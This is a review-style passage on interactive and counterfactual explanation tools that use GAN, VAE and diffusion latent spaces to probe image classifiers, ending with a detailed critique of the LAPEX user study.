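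These measures also require the true factors to be known, and in most real datasets they aren't. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) says that interpreting latent spaces without that knowledge is still a significant challenge, and proposes an index that doesn't need it. Even in a well-trained model, a factor such as hair colour may be spread over several dimensions. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) says that matching dimensions to factors by hand is time-consuming and introduces a procedure that does it automatically, but the data must already be labelled with the factors.

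Users can also correct the directions themselves. In *GANravel* (2023), a participant started with a direction that added glasses to a face but also changed its age and gender, then used the tool to remove the unwanted changes. This approach requires users to know which factor they want, so it is more useful for testing an idea about a classifier than for discovering one.

### Previews and local directions

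Later studies have used the reconstruction task to compare interfaces. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to recreate faces with between one and ten sliders. The sliders moved the face along directions that PCA had found in the latent space of StyleGAN2, an image generator. In half of the tasks, each slider also had five small previews of the faces it would produce. Dang and colleagues left out the similarity percentage because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had focused only on it.

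Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and the time by about 23 seconds, and made the final match less accurate. With previews, the number of actions stopped rising after about four sliders and people moved more directly towards the target, but they were not significantly faster or more accurate. Of the 51 people who commented on the two designs, 37% preferred previews and 8% preferred plain sliders.

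Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly gave people "interaction knowledge", meaning they learned to use the sliders without necessarily being able to explain them. The study did not directly test whether people could explain a slider, but the comments fit this conclusion. When asked how to improve the interface, 35% of those who answered wanted labels. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once, fewer than the 10 or 20 dimensions in Zeng and colleagues' VAEs.

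All of these sliders move along the same directions wherever the user starts. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses local directions instead. Suppose all realistic images lie on a circle of radius 1. Moving up by 0.1 from the point (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1), which is only 0.005 away from the circle. The same move from (0, 1) leads to (0, 1.1), which is 0.1 away, so moving up stays close to the realistic images only from the first point. LatentGandr divides the latent space into overlapping neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each. The user picks a neighbourhood from an overview, then explores it through grids of images. On pictures of wild animals, six local directions represented the data more accurately than eight global ones.

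In a pilot study, 15 university students recreated six animal pictures with LatentGandr and six with a version of GANSlider that had previews. Both tools had eight dimensions. Accuracy was similar, but participants used more actions and more time with LatentGandr. They found it easier to choose a starting point with LatentGandr and easier to make fine adjustments with GANSlider. They found both tools slightly opaque, especially when a slider changed several features at once.

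Li and colleagues' geometric measurements support their conclusion that LatentGandr outperforms methods based on global PCA, but their pilot doesn't show that it helps people. The pilot also can't isolate the effect of local directions, because the two tools had different screens. Local directions may even be harder to learn, since what a user discovers about a direction in one neighbourhood may not apply in the next.

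### Connecting the dimensions to a classifier

A person could learn what every dimension of a generator does and still know nothing about a separate classifier. The Identikit Game shows no predictions, and neither did the experiments by Ross, Dang, Li and their colleagues. Someone who discovers that a slider opens the loop of a nine has learned something about the generator, but not whether the classifier's predictions depend on the loop.

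To connect the two, a tool has to run the classifier f on each decoded instance and show the result, f(g(z)), as the user moves the sliders. Zeng and colleagues' coloured grid does this. Vanbrabant and colleagues also distinguish explaining a VAE from using it to probe a classifier. They wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier interactive system built mainly for the second purpose, though Zeng and colleagues' tool seems to be one.

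Disentanglement matters here too. Suppose a classifier gives four versions of a digit these invented probabilities of being a nine:

| | Thin line | Thick line |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Open loop | 0.08 | 0.10 |

If the loop and the line thickness have separate sliders, a user can see that the loop strongly affects the prediction and the thickness hardly matters. If one slider opens the loop and thickens the line at the same time, the user sees the prediction fall from 0.95 to 0.10 but can't tell which change caused it. The same problem arises when researchers alter images of faces to test a classifier for bias.

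As with a coloured map, only a test without the tool would show that users have learned how the classifier behaves. A second group should use the same sliders beforehand without seeing any predictions. If both groups then predicted the classifier's output for new, real images equally well, the first group would have learned nothing from the on-screen predictions that it couldn't have guessed from the images.

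## Finding a classifier's biases by changing images in latent space

A person who changes one thing in an image and watches the prediction may catch a classifier relying on something it shouldn't. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) used a face-editing tool to argue that a smile classifier reacts to skin tone and make-up, and that static explanations hide such biases and give users a false sense of understanding. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on images with planted biases and asked 240 participants to find the biases, some with the help of images generated in latent space.

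### Mixing the styles of two faces

Kirchler and colleagues generate faces with StyleGAN2. This network converts a random vector into another vector w, called a style, and then feeds w into each of its layers. It uses 18 layers to generate a 1024 × 1024 pixel image. The early layers mostly set the pose and shape of the face, while the late ones set its colours and fine texture. Giving different styles to different layers can therefore combine the shape of one face with the colouring of another.

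StyleGAN2 has no encoder, so the tool has to search for a style w that reproduces a real photograph. It compares the generated image g(w) with the photograph and repeatedly adjusts w to reduce the difference. This process, called inversion, takes up to two minutes per photograph. Using a separate style for each layer would reproduce the photograph more closely but make the result harder to edit, so the researchers use the same w in every layer.

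The user then picks a reference face with its own style w′ and decides, for each layer or group of layers, how far to move towards it:

style used in the layer = (1 − t) w + t w′

The layer keeps the original style at t = 0 and takes the reference's style at t = 1. If the user sets t = 0 in the early layers and t = 1 in the late ones, the original face should take on the reference's colouring. Edits appear almost at once, and the tool sorts the edited faces by the classifier's score, which runs from −1 for "not smiling" to 1 for "smiling". The results depend heavily on the reference. For example, to test the effect of make-up, a user would look for someone of similar age, facing the same way, who wears a different amount of make-up.

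### What moved the smile score

The smile classifier classified 93.6% of its validation images correctly. On the five faces that Kirchler and colleagues discuss, four kinds of heatmap mainly highlighted the area around the mouth, where people also look for a smile, but the results of the edits were more worrying.

| Face | Original prediction | Change of skin tone | More make-up | Change of mouth |
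|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uncertain | Darker skin and hair: confident "not smiling" | Confident "smiling" | Not reported |
| B | Very confident "smiling" | Darker: no change | Not reported | Closed: small drop |
| C | "Not smiling" | Darker: more confident "not smiling" | Slightly towards "smiling" | Slight smile: "smiling" |
| D | Uncertain | Lighter skin, brighter image: "smiling" | "Not smiling" | Not reported |
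| E | "Smiling" | Little change | Not reported | Closed: small drop |

The training images were photographs of celebrities. Women at public events are more likely than other celebrities both to wear make-up and to smile, so the classifier may have learned to associate the two. On face D, however, make-up had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that make-up may affect the classifier differently for people with different skin colours, but five faces are too few to tell.

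The edits also changed more than the user intended. When face A got darker skin and hair, its eyes became slightly larger, and Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the score. They also say that skin tone can't always be separated from lighting. The shape of the mouth hardly changed, so the flip in face A's prediction shows that the classifier responds to something else in the edit, but the cause may not have been skin tone alone.

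The score can make the classifier look more robust than it is. The researchers compute it as tanh(ℓ), where ℓ is the logit, or log-odds, and tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1. If an edit lowers the logit by 2, a face with a starting logit of 0 sees its score drop from 0 to −0.96, while a face with a starting logit of 5 sees its score drop from 0.9999 to 0.995. The classifier was already very confident that face B was smiling, so darker skin or a closed mouth may have changed its logit as much as the edits to other faces changed theirs. The paper reports only scores, so readers can't check this without the logits.

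The heatmaps and the edits also contradict each other less than they seem to. A classifier that relies on lipstick, or on the tone of the skin around the mouth, could produce a heatmap centred on the mouth. Kirchler and colleagues similarly say that heatmaps can register colour but are bad at communicating it. A user who sees a bright patch over the mouth will naturally think of the mouth's shape, and so may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate heatmap.

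For comparison, the researchers also changed faces automatically. They fitted a linear model that predicts an attribute, such as heavy make-up, from the latent vector, and then moved each face's latent vector in the direction of the model's weights. The make-up direction also altered the face's shape and expression, so the results were useless for testing a smile classifier. Someone editing by hand can notice this and try another reference. But they can also keep the edits that fit their suspicions and discard the rest, and Kirchler and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may persist in an interactive tool.

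They also explored a classifier that separates oxeye daisies from California poppies. Unsurprisingly, it relied mostly on colour, but it labelled a flower with white petals and a yellow centre as a poppy when the flower had a poppy's shape. A summary such as "the model uses colour" would leave out this exception.

The researchers made all of these findings by using the tool themselves, and they report no tests with other people. The findings show what experts could learn from an editor they had built, but they don't show that users in general need interactivity to understand a classifier. The researchers also didn't compare the tool with the simplest alternative, sorting real photographs by the classifier's score and looking for what those at each end have in common.

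### Peeky, Stretchy and the planted biases

Sixt and colleagues made that comparison on images for which they knew the right answers. Their dataset, Two4Two, contains computer-generated pictures of two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has a spine of four blocks and legs made of four more. One pair of legs slides along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of these legs. The animal is always a Peeky below 0.48, always a Stretchy above 0.52, and equally likely to be either in between.

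The researchers added two biases to the pictures. Peekies tend to have cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones, but only when the legs already make the class clear, so the blocks' shape adds no information. Colour is informative because Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies blue when the position of the legs is ambiguous. This difference shrinks as the position becomes clearer. Learning the colour bias therefore helps a classifier, but a person looking through the pictures will find it hard to spot. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

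A classifier doesn't necessarily use a bias in the data. To check whether it did, the researchers compared its predictions for pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. They counted how often the predicted class flipped, and calculated R², the share of the variation in the logit explained by a straight line fitted to the changes.

| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
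| Position of legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour of animal | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Rotation to the side | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Colour of background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

On this basis the study counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (bending and rotation) as irrelevant. The answer for posture is debatable, because bending the animal flips almost as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks. Rounder blocks tend to push the prediction towards Stretchy, though, whereas bending pushes it either way. Participants who noticed that posture sometimes matters and called it relevant lost a point, even though their answer was defensible.

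### Running a classifier backwards

The classifier is an invertible neural network, which means that its layers can also run in reverse. Run forwards, they turn an image x into a vector z = φ(x), and a linear formula turns z into a logit, f = w·z + b. Run backwards, they turn any z into an image, φ⁻¹(z). To generate a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues move z along the classifier's own weight vector w and run the layers in reverse:

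x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + a w)

The size of the step, a, determines exactly how much the logit changes:

w·(z + a w) + b = f + a (w·w)

In an example with two latent coordinates, w = (3, 4) and b = 0, so w·w = 25. An image at z = (−1, 0.5) has a logit of −1. If positive logits stand for Stretchy, the classifier gives the image a 27% probability of being a Stretchy. Adding aw to z with a = 0.08 raises the logit by 0.08 × 25 = 2. The new point is (−0.76, 0.82), with a logit of 1 and a probability of 73%. No shorter step raises the logit by 2.

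In this design, the classifier and the generator are the same network, so an image generated for a logit of 1 gets a logit of 1 when it goes back in. With StyleGAN2 or a VAE, a separate network generates the image, and a flaw in that network may cause a strange prediction. However, the method works only for classifiers with this design. This one has 261 million parameters, and the researchers trained it partly to generate realistic images. It labelled 96.7% of test images correctly.

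### Interpolations against a plain grid of images

The researchers registered their hypotheses and main statistical tests before collecting data. In a preliminary study with 50 people, only 49% of those analysed recognised from images sorted by prediction that colour mattered, so a better method could still raise that share. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier paper on the dataset, had also used example images with predictions as the baseline in a 30-person study.

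The main study assigned 80 people to each of three displays, all with 50 images in ten rows of five.

The plain grid showed ordinary pictures from the dataset in five columns, from "very certain" of one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" of the other. The interpolation display used the same column labels, but each row showed a single animal changing as it moved along w. The concept display came from a method that looks for recurring patterns in a hidden layer and highlights the parts of an image where each pattern is active.

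Participants held academic degrees and knew nothing about the animals beforehand. They watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and gave a written reason. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers showed low effort or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The percentages below are the share of answers that were correct.

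| Attribute | Interpolations (62 people) | Plain grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The researchers had predicted that interpolations would work better than the grid. The overall difference of 3.7 points was not significant (P = 0.441), though a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers excluded 18 of the 80 people who saw interpolations but only nine of the 80 who saw the grid. If the excluded people were the most confused by what they saw, the true gap is even smaller.

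The results by attribute are more informative than the total. Everyone who saw interpolations recognised that the legs mattered, and far more of them found the colour bias, but they did worse on the background. Sixt and colleagues did not preregister these comparisons, but they corrected for the number of tests. The gain on colour and the loss on background were equally significant (P = 0.033 for both), so the evidence that interpolations suggest false biases is as strong as the evidence that they reveal hidden ones.

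Colour was hard to find in the grid because many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. One participant saw blue and red animals among both the Stretchies and the Peekies and concluded that colour couldn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. An interpolation makes the bias easier to find because the animal stays the same while its colour shifts with the prediction, so there are fewer exceptions.

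People who saw the concept display did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They usually rejected the attributes that mattered and accepted those that didn't, and 81% thought the background was relevant. Highlighting a region can't separate attributes that occupy the same pixels. As one participant wrote, a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation was important. This supports Kirchler and colleagues' complaint about heatmaps, which have the same limitation. However, the concepts in this study correlated only weakly with the logit, at 0.34 or less, so another method of finding concepts might do better.

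### How a slight change in the background misled people

The background changed slightly when an animal moved along w, though it shouldn't have changed at all, since the classifier has no consistent preference for any background colour. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to predict an image's attributes, then applied it to the interpolations. From one end of a path to the other, the position of the legs changed by 0.66 on average, the shape of the blocks by 0.62, the colour of the animal by 0.44 and the background by 0.045.

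The slight change in the background misled some participants. In the interpolation group, 29 participants wrote that the background didn't change. Another 21 noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. One explained, "The background color changes in every case, it's also a little subtle." The other nine decided that such a small change couldn't be important. They were right about the background, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The shape of the blocks changed almost as much as the position of the legs, although changing the legs flips about ten times as many predictions. The network probably changes the shape so much because round blocks and outward legs go together in its training images. Participants only judged whether an attribute was relevant, so the study couldn't show how many of them overestimated the importance of shape.

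Participants looked at fixed images and could not control the movement through latent space, so the experiment tests that movement but does not directly test interactivity. An editor might have prevented the mistake about the background, because a user who suspected that the background mattered could have changed it alone and seen no consistent effect. This is speculation, and more control doesn't always help. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 64 people and found that letting users control how counterfactuals were generated did not improve their objective understanding.

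Another remedy is to constrain what the generator may change. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each counterfactual should ideally modify only one concept, and a set of them should together reveal everything the classifier uses. The Two4Two interpolations change legs, shape and colour at once. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025) warns that counterfactuals can encourage confirmation bias when any part of the image is allowed to change. Restricting changes to the animal would have kept the background fixed, but it wouldn't have separated the animal's colour from the shape of its blocks.

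### Checking a generator with classifiers whose targets are known

Since 2021, many researchers have moved from GANs such as StyleGAN2 to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left. One reason, according to *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), is that GANs are often limited to a single kind of image, such as faces. Diffusion models can edit a wider range of images, but they still make unintended changes. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that adds a bus-like blob to a street scene. If the prediction flips, the user will conclude that buses matter to the classifier, even though it may only have reacted to the altered pixels.

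Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, measured how large such side effects can be. Their diffusion model has seven "knobs", one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use to assess skin lesions. Turning a knob from 0 to 1 should add one feature and leave the rest of the lesion unchanged. The researchers checked this with a separate network trained on experts' labels. The pigmentation knob raised that network's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but its reading for a blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The network was imperfect, which could explain some of this. Even so, the knob is like an entangled slider, so a rise in the melanoma score could have more than one cause.

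To test whether the knobs were still useful, the researchers trained control classifiers to detect a single known feature. If the method works, the knob for that feature should change the control's output the most. The first attempt failed for the blue-whitish veil. Almost no image in the dataset had a clear veil, so the "high veil" and "low veil" training images barely differed in veil and differed much more in blood vessels. The control classifier responded more strongly to the knobs for vessels and pigmentation than to the knob for veil, probably because it had learned the wrong feature.

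Rahman and colleagues next paired each image that had a feature with one that lacked it but was similar in the other six. Each of the 16 controls trained on these pairs, four for each of four features, responded most strongly to the right knob in at least three of its four tests. When the second network supplied the labels, all 12 controls for three of the features passed, and the fourth feature had too few pairs to test. So a knob with side effects can still identify a classifier's main target, at least when the classifier has only one.

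Rahman and colleagues trained 18 other classifiers on shuffled labels, which gave them nothing real to learn, yet their outputs also changed significantly when the knobs were turned. A change in a prediction is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than it would be for a classifier that has learned nothing. The pigmentation knob met this standard, raising the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another, by about four times as much as in the classifiers with shuffled labels. Because the knob has side effects, the veil could still be the cause.

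The same check would strengthen the evidence on smiles. Kirchler and colleagues could have tested the same edits on a classifier trained on shuffled smile labels. If darker skin had changed that classifier's score just as much, the evidence of bias would be less convincing.

### Later user studies of generated images

In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) generate alterfactuals, which change an image as much as possible while keeping both the prediction and the distance to the classifier's decision boundary the same. For a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers, an alterfactual may change a boot's colour and the width of its shaft, while a counterfactual would remove the shaft. Seeing large changes that don't affect the prediction could correct the kind of mistake people made about the background of Two4Two.

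Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 131 people aged 18 to 29 to see counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. Each person predicted the classifier's output for eight images, half of which it had misclassified, and then rated how relevant four features were. People who saw alterfactuals, with or without counterfactuals, predicted significantly better than those who saw only counterfactuals or no explanation. They found no significant benefit from counterfactuals alone.

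They describe the prediction task as a measure of local understanding, but participants could do well on it without understanding much. Participants saw the explanations while making their predictions, and an alterfactual by definition has the same predicted class as the original, so someone who thought the alterfactual looked like a boot could answer "boot". A test on new images without explanations would have ruled this out.

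The relevance ratings are closer to what Sixt and colleagues measured, and the four groups did not differ significantly on them. Even people who saw no explanation identified the relevant features very well, presumably because everyone knows how boots differ from sneakers. The answer key was also uncertain, since the researchers had chosen the features partly with SHAP and LIME. Two4Two avoids both problems because its animals are unfamiliar and its biases are known. Participants were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of explanation (3.5 to 3.7 points), even though some helped more with prediction than others.

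Newer studies have asked experts to judge images from diffusion models. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of healthy retinas to show diabetic eye disease, and photographs of diseased retinas to look healthy. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, tried to pick out the generated photograph from a set of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted about 90% of the images generated by an older method.

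Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or diseased. They correctly graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones. The generated photographs were ones that most participants in the earlier task had mistaken for real, so they don't represent the method's typical output. This is still good evidence that the method can add and remove signs of disease that doctors recognise.

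The realism of the generated images is no evidence that doctors learn how the classifier works, and it may even get in the way. When an ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model, the lesions added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. To make them clear, Ilanchezian and colleagues also used a second classifier, which was less accurate but trained to resist tiny misleading changes to an image. When they turned diseased retinas into healthy ones, the diffusion model removed lesions even when only the ordinary classifier guided it. A convincing image may therefore reflect what the diffusion model and the second classifier have learned about diseased eyes more than what the ordinary classifier relies on. That isn't a problem for teaching, one of the uses the researchers propose. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) also uses generated counterfactuals to help people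 learn visual categories.

An image that corrects a classifier's mistakes also hides them, which is a serious problem when the goal is to find the classifier's faults. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead calculates the changes to an image from the classifier alone. It leaves to future work whether clinicians find the resulting images useful for auditing a model.

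## LAPEX: a generated map compared with a static one

Participants in the Two4Two experiment saw fixed images and couldn't generate new ones to check a suspicion. LAPEX (Latent-space Proxy Exploration) lets users generate new images for this purpose. Vanbrabant et al. published it in June 2026 with a study comparing it to a map of existing images only. Like the tools by Zeng et al. and Kirchler et al., LAPEX uses a generator to probe a separate classifier.

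### How the map gets its colours

The generator is a β-VAE trained on the same images as the classifier, with separate VAEs for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for pictures of clothes, shoes and bags (FashionMNIST). Both datasets have ten classes and small greyscale images. The VAE for digits has two latent coordinates and a β of 16, so its latent space is already a map. The VAE for fashion has 16 coordinates and a β of 8, so LAPEX flattens its latent space with PCA.

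Each dot on the map is an image from the dataset. It has up to three coloured slices, for the true label, the classifier's prediction for the image and its prediction for the VAE's reconstruction. If the two predictions differ, the VAE has changed something that affects the classifier's output, which is a reason to be wary of the generated images nearby. LAPEX also marks typical images, called prototypes, and atypical ones, called criticisms. Hovering over a dot shows the reconstruction, the predicted class, the classifier's confidence and the nearest real images from each class.

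The latent grid colours the space between the dots. For each cell, LAPEX uses inverse PCA to find a point in the latent space, decodes that point into an image and runs the classifier on the image. The cell takes the colour of the predicted class, with a stronger colour when the classifier is more confident.

Suppose a VAE has three latent coordinates and the average image is at (0.2, 0, −0.1). The map's horizontal direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its vertical direction is (0, 0, 1). The cell at (2, −1) then stands for the point

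(0.2, 0, −0.1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.4, 1.6, −1.1)

If the classifier labels the image decoded from this point as a coat, the cell gets the colour for coats. A real image can lie three units away, in the direction the map leaves out, and still appear on top of this cell. Its dot may then have a different colour from the cell without either being wrong.

The fashion map leaves out 14 directions of a 16-dimensional space, so its grid is a flat sheet through that space. Li and colleagues warn that points on such a sheet are not guaranteed to be close to the data. Vanbrabant and colleagues see it as an advantage that each cell decodes to exactly one image, because this clears up areas where dots of several classes overlap. Those areas do look tidier, but on the fashion map the overlapping images may all be far from the sheet, in which case the cell's colour doesn't describe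 any of them.

### The slider, the triangles and the hulls

To see how one class turns into another, the user selects two cells and moves a slider between them. The slider runs from 0 at the first cell to 1 at the second, and LAPEX decodes and classifies the latent point at that position on the straight line between them. A path from a coat to a bag might look like this, with invented values:

| Slider position | Decoded image | Prediction |
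|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coat | Coat, 97% |
| 0.25 | Coat with faint sleeves | Coat, 88% |
| 0.5 | Wide body without sleeves | Shirt, 45% |
| 0.75 | Rectangle with a faint handle | Bag, 83% |
| 1 | Bag | Bag, 98% |

The classifier stops predicting a coat at about the point where the sleeves disappear. The body has also become wider, so the user can't tell which change caused the switch, as with any entangled slider.

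The latent triangles are an alternative to the grid that stays closer to real images. LAPEX connects prototypes and criticisms into triangles by Delaunay triangulation, which ensures that the circle through a triangle's corners never contains another point. It then decodes the average of the corners, classifies the result and gives the whole triangle one colour. Because LAPEX tests only one point per triangle, whatever its size, a decision boundary can cross a large triangle without appearing on the map. LAPEX can also display interpolated images, decoded from points between two neighbouring corners.

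Convex hulls don't use the decoder. A hull is the outline a rubber band would make around all the dots of one predicted class, so a single outlier can stretch it a long way. Vanbrabant and colleagues write that hulls are not decision boundaries. Yet the help text for participants described hulls as an aid to understanding the model's "decision boundaries", which may have encouraged participants to confuse the two.

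### Choosing a VAE that matches the classifier

The VAE learns from the images alone, so its map may have little to do with the classifier. To address this, Vanbrabant and colleagues train many VAEs with different values of β and numbers of latent coordinates, then choose among them. They measure image quality by reconstruction error and Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of generated and real images. They also check how often the classifier gives a reconstruction the same label as the original.

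An image and its reconstruction can get the same label for different reasons. To detect this, the researchers use ShapGAP, the average distance between two sets of SHAP values:

ShapGAP = (1/n) Σ d(S(xᵢ), S′(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of images, S(xᵢ) holds the SHAP values for image i and S′(xᵢ) those for its reconstruction. The distance d can be Euclidean, or it can be the cosine distance, which compares only the proportions between the features and ignores their overall size. Take an image with just two features, and two possible reconstructions:

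| SHAP values, original | SHAP values, reconstruction | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.21 | 0 |

In the top row, the SHAP values add up to 0.5 for both images, so the output could be identical even though the features have swapped roles. In the bottom row, the features keep their relative importance, but the output moves only half as far from the reference. The cosine distance does not reflect this change. Vanbrabant and colleagues don't specify which distance they used.

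The last measure is random triplet accuracy, which resembles the three-instance test that Bodria used for ILS. It compares distances in the VAE's latent space with distances between the classifier's logits, so a high score means that images with similar logits tend to be close together in the latent space. The developer rules out any VAE that another one beats on every measure, then picks the remaining VAE that best matches the classifier without losing too much image quality.

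This is a sensible procedure, but the paper doesn't report how the two VAEs in the study scored. If the classifier relabelled one reconstruction in ten, for example, users would need to know that before relying on the map. The tests also cover only reconstructions of real images, so a VAE could pass them and still produce poor images in the empty parts of the grid.

### Sixteen computer scientists and four tasks

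Vanbrabant and colleagues recruited 16 researchers with a computer science background from their own institute. Each participant used both LAPEX and a baseline, one with the digits dataset and the other with the fashion dataset, and the order varied between participants. The baseline was a t-SNE map of the classifier's output layer, with dots and hulls but no generated images. Sessions lasted 98 minutes on average, and participants thought aloud.

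| Task | Digits | Fashion |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Outline and explain where predictions change between 1 and 7 | The same for coat and pullover |
| Counterfactual | Find a predicted 7 and explain what would make it a 9 | The same for coat and bag |
| Similarity | Rank three pairs of digits from most to least similar | The same for three pairs of garments |
| Trust | Judge in which of three regions to trust the predictions | The same |

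The researchers scored the first three tasks from 0 to 1. On the counterfactual task, participants averaged 63% with the static map and 90% with LAPEX. The difference was significant (p < 0.05), with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 52 percentage points. Ten of the 16 participants said the most useful difference between the versions was the ability to morph images.

The effect was smaller than the study could reliably detect. Its standardised size, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 0.63. The researchers calculated that 16 people give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.75. If the true effect is 0.63, a repeat of the study would find a significant difference only about two times in three. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after a strict correction for three scored tasks.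 LAPEX probably helps with this task, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Participants also had the tool in view when they showed this benefit, and its slider practically gives the answer by showing a seven turning into a nine. A good description of how the two digits differ would probably count as correct whatever the classifier relies on. The paper doesn't report whether the scorers knew which version a participant had used.

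Scores on the boundary task did not differ significantly. However, the eight people who used LAPEX first were more confident in their answers with the static map (median 5 out of 5) than with LAPEX (median 4). Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute this to the clearer clusters that t-SNE produces. With LAPEX, one participant expected a line between two classes but found a third class in between.

Similarity scores didn't differ significantly between the two versions either, but they did between the datasets, with a median of 0.75 for fashion and 0.375 for digits. Participants got 0.25 points for each pair they put in the right order and another 0.25 if the whole ranking was right. The six possible rankings score 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so random guessing would also give a median of 0.375. The digit task may therefore have been too hard or too ambiguous to reveal a difference between the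 maps. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided which ranking was correct, and two digits can look alike to a person without being alike to the classifier.

### Questionnaires and the order of use

Participants rated both versions about equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median rating for the quality of the explanations was 0.75 with the static map and 0.81 with LAPEX. Median satisfaction was 0.76 with the static map and 0.74 with LAPEX, and median trust was 0.81 and 0.83. The satisfaction questionnaire asked whether people knew how the underlying model worked, and the answers didn't differ significantly between versions. People's confidence in their answers across the four tasks didn't differ significantly either, averaging 3.9 out of 5 with the static map and 3.8 with LAPEX.

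Only two of the 25 questions showed a significant difference between the versions. People agreed more strongly that they could change the level of detail in LAPEX, which is unsurprising given its extra displays. They also agreed more strongly that LAPEX worked quickly, although they didn't finish the tasks any faster. With 25 questions, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

Trust varied with which map people used first. The median participant who started with LAPEX trusted it 0.25 points more than the static map on a five-point scale, while the median participant who started with the static map trusted LAPEX 0.13 points less. Vanbrabant and colleagues report this difference between the groups as significant, but the confidence interval for the difference in means runs from −0.05 to 0.80, and their earlier test for an order effect was not significant (p = 0.08). The evidence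 is better for a question about whether the tool works well, on which the groups differed by 1.25 points, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.13.

The comments fit the idea that people noticed when features disappeared. After switching to the static map, one participant said, "here you don't have the cool morphing, which I think is a shame". But people who gained those features halfway through didn't trust the tool more, so the order effect is weak evidence that the features are valuable.

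### Trusting a region with no real images

For the trust task, the facilitator pointed out three regions of the map and asked participants where they trusted the model's predictions. One region contained images of a single class, another contained overlapping classes, and the third was outside the data and had no real images. The third region was blank on the static map, but LAPEX's grid filled it with generated images, many of which the classifier labelled confidently.

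Nine of the 16 participants ranked the empty region higher with LAPEX than with the static map. Five of them had trusted the overlapping region more than the empty one on the static map, and reversed that order with LAPEX. The other four moved the empty region above the single-class region, where real images and consistent predictions supported the classifier. One participant said the grid had reduced their uncertainty about the empty space.

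If the decoder draws an obvious pair of trousers and the classifier labels it "trouser", the prediction for that image is right, but it isn't evidence that the classifier is reliable on unfamiliar inputs. The decoder has learned to draw things that resemble the training images, so it tends to turn even a remote location in the latent space into a recognisable garment. An unfamiliar image, such as a photograph of an umbrella, would first go through the encoder, which might place it among the bags. The grid can't show what the classifier does with such an image.

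High confidence, shown as a strong colour, isn't a good reason to trust a prediction in an empty region of the map either. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a very common kind of neural network is almost always confident about inputs far from its training data. Such a network is piecewise linear, so far enough out in one direction its logits change at a constant rate and the leading class's margin keeps growing. With two classes and a margin that grows from zero by 0.3 per unit of distance, the network's confidence is 57% after one unit, 95% after ten and 99.99% after 30. This result may not fully apply to the study by Vanbrabant and colleagues, because pixel values are bounded, which limits how far an image can be from the training data, and because they don't describe their classifiers.

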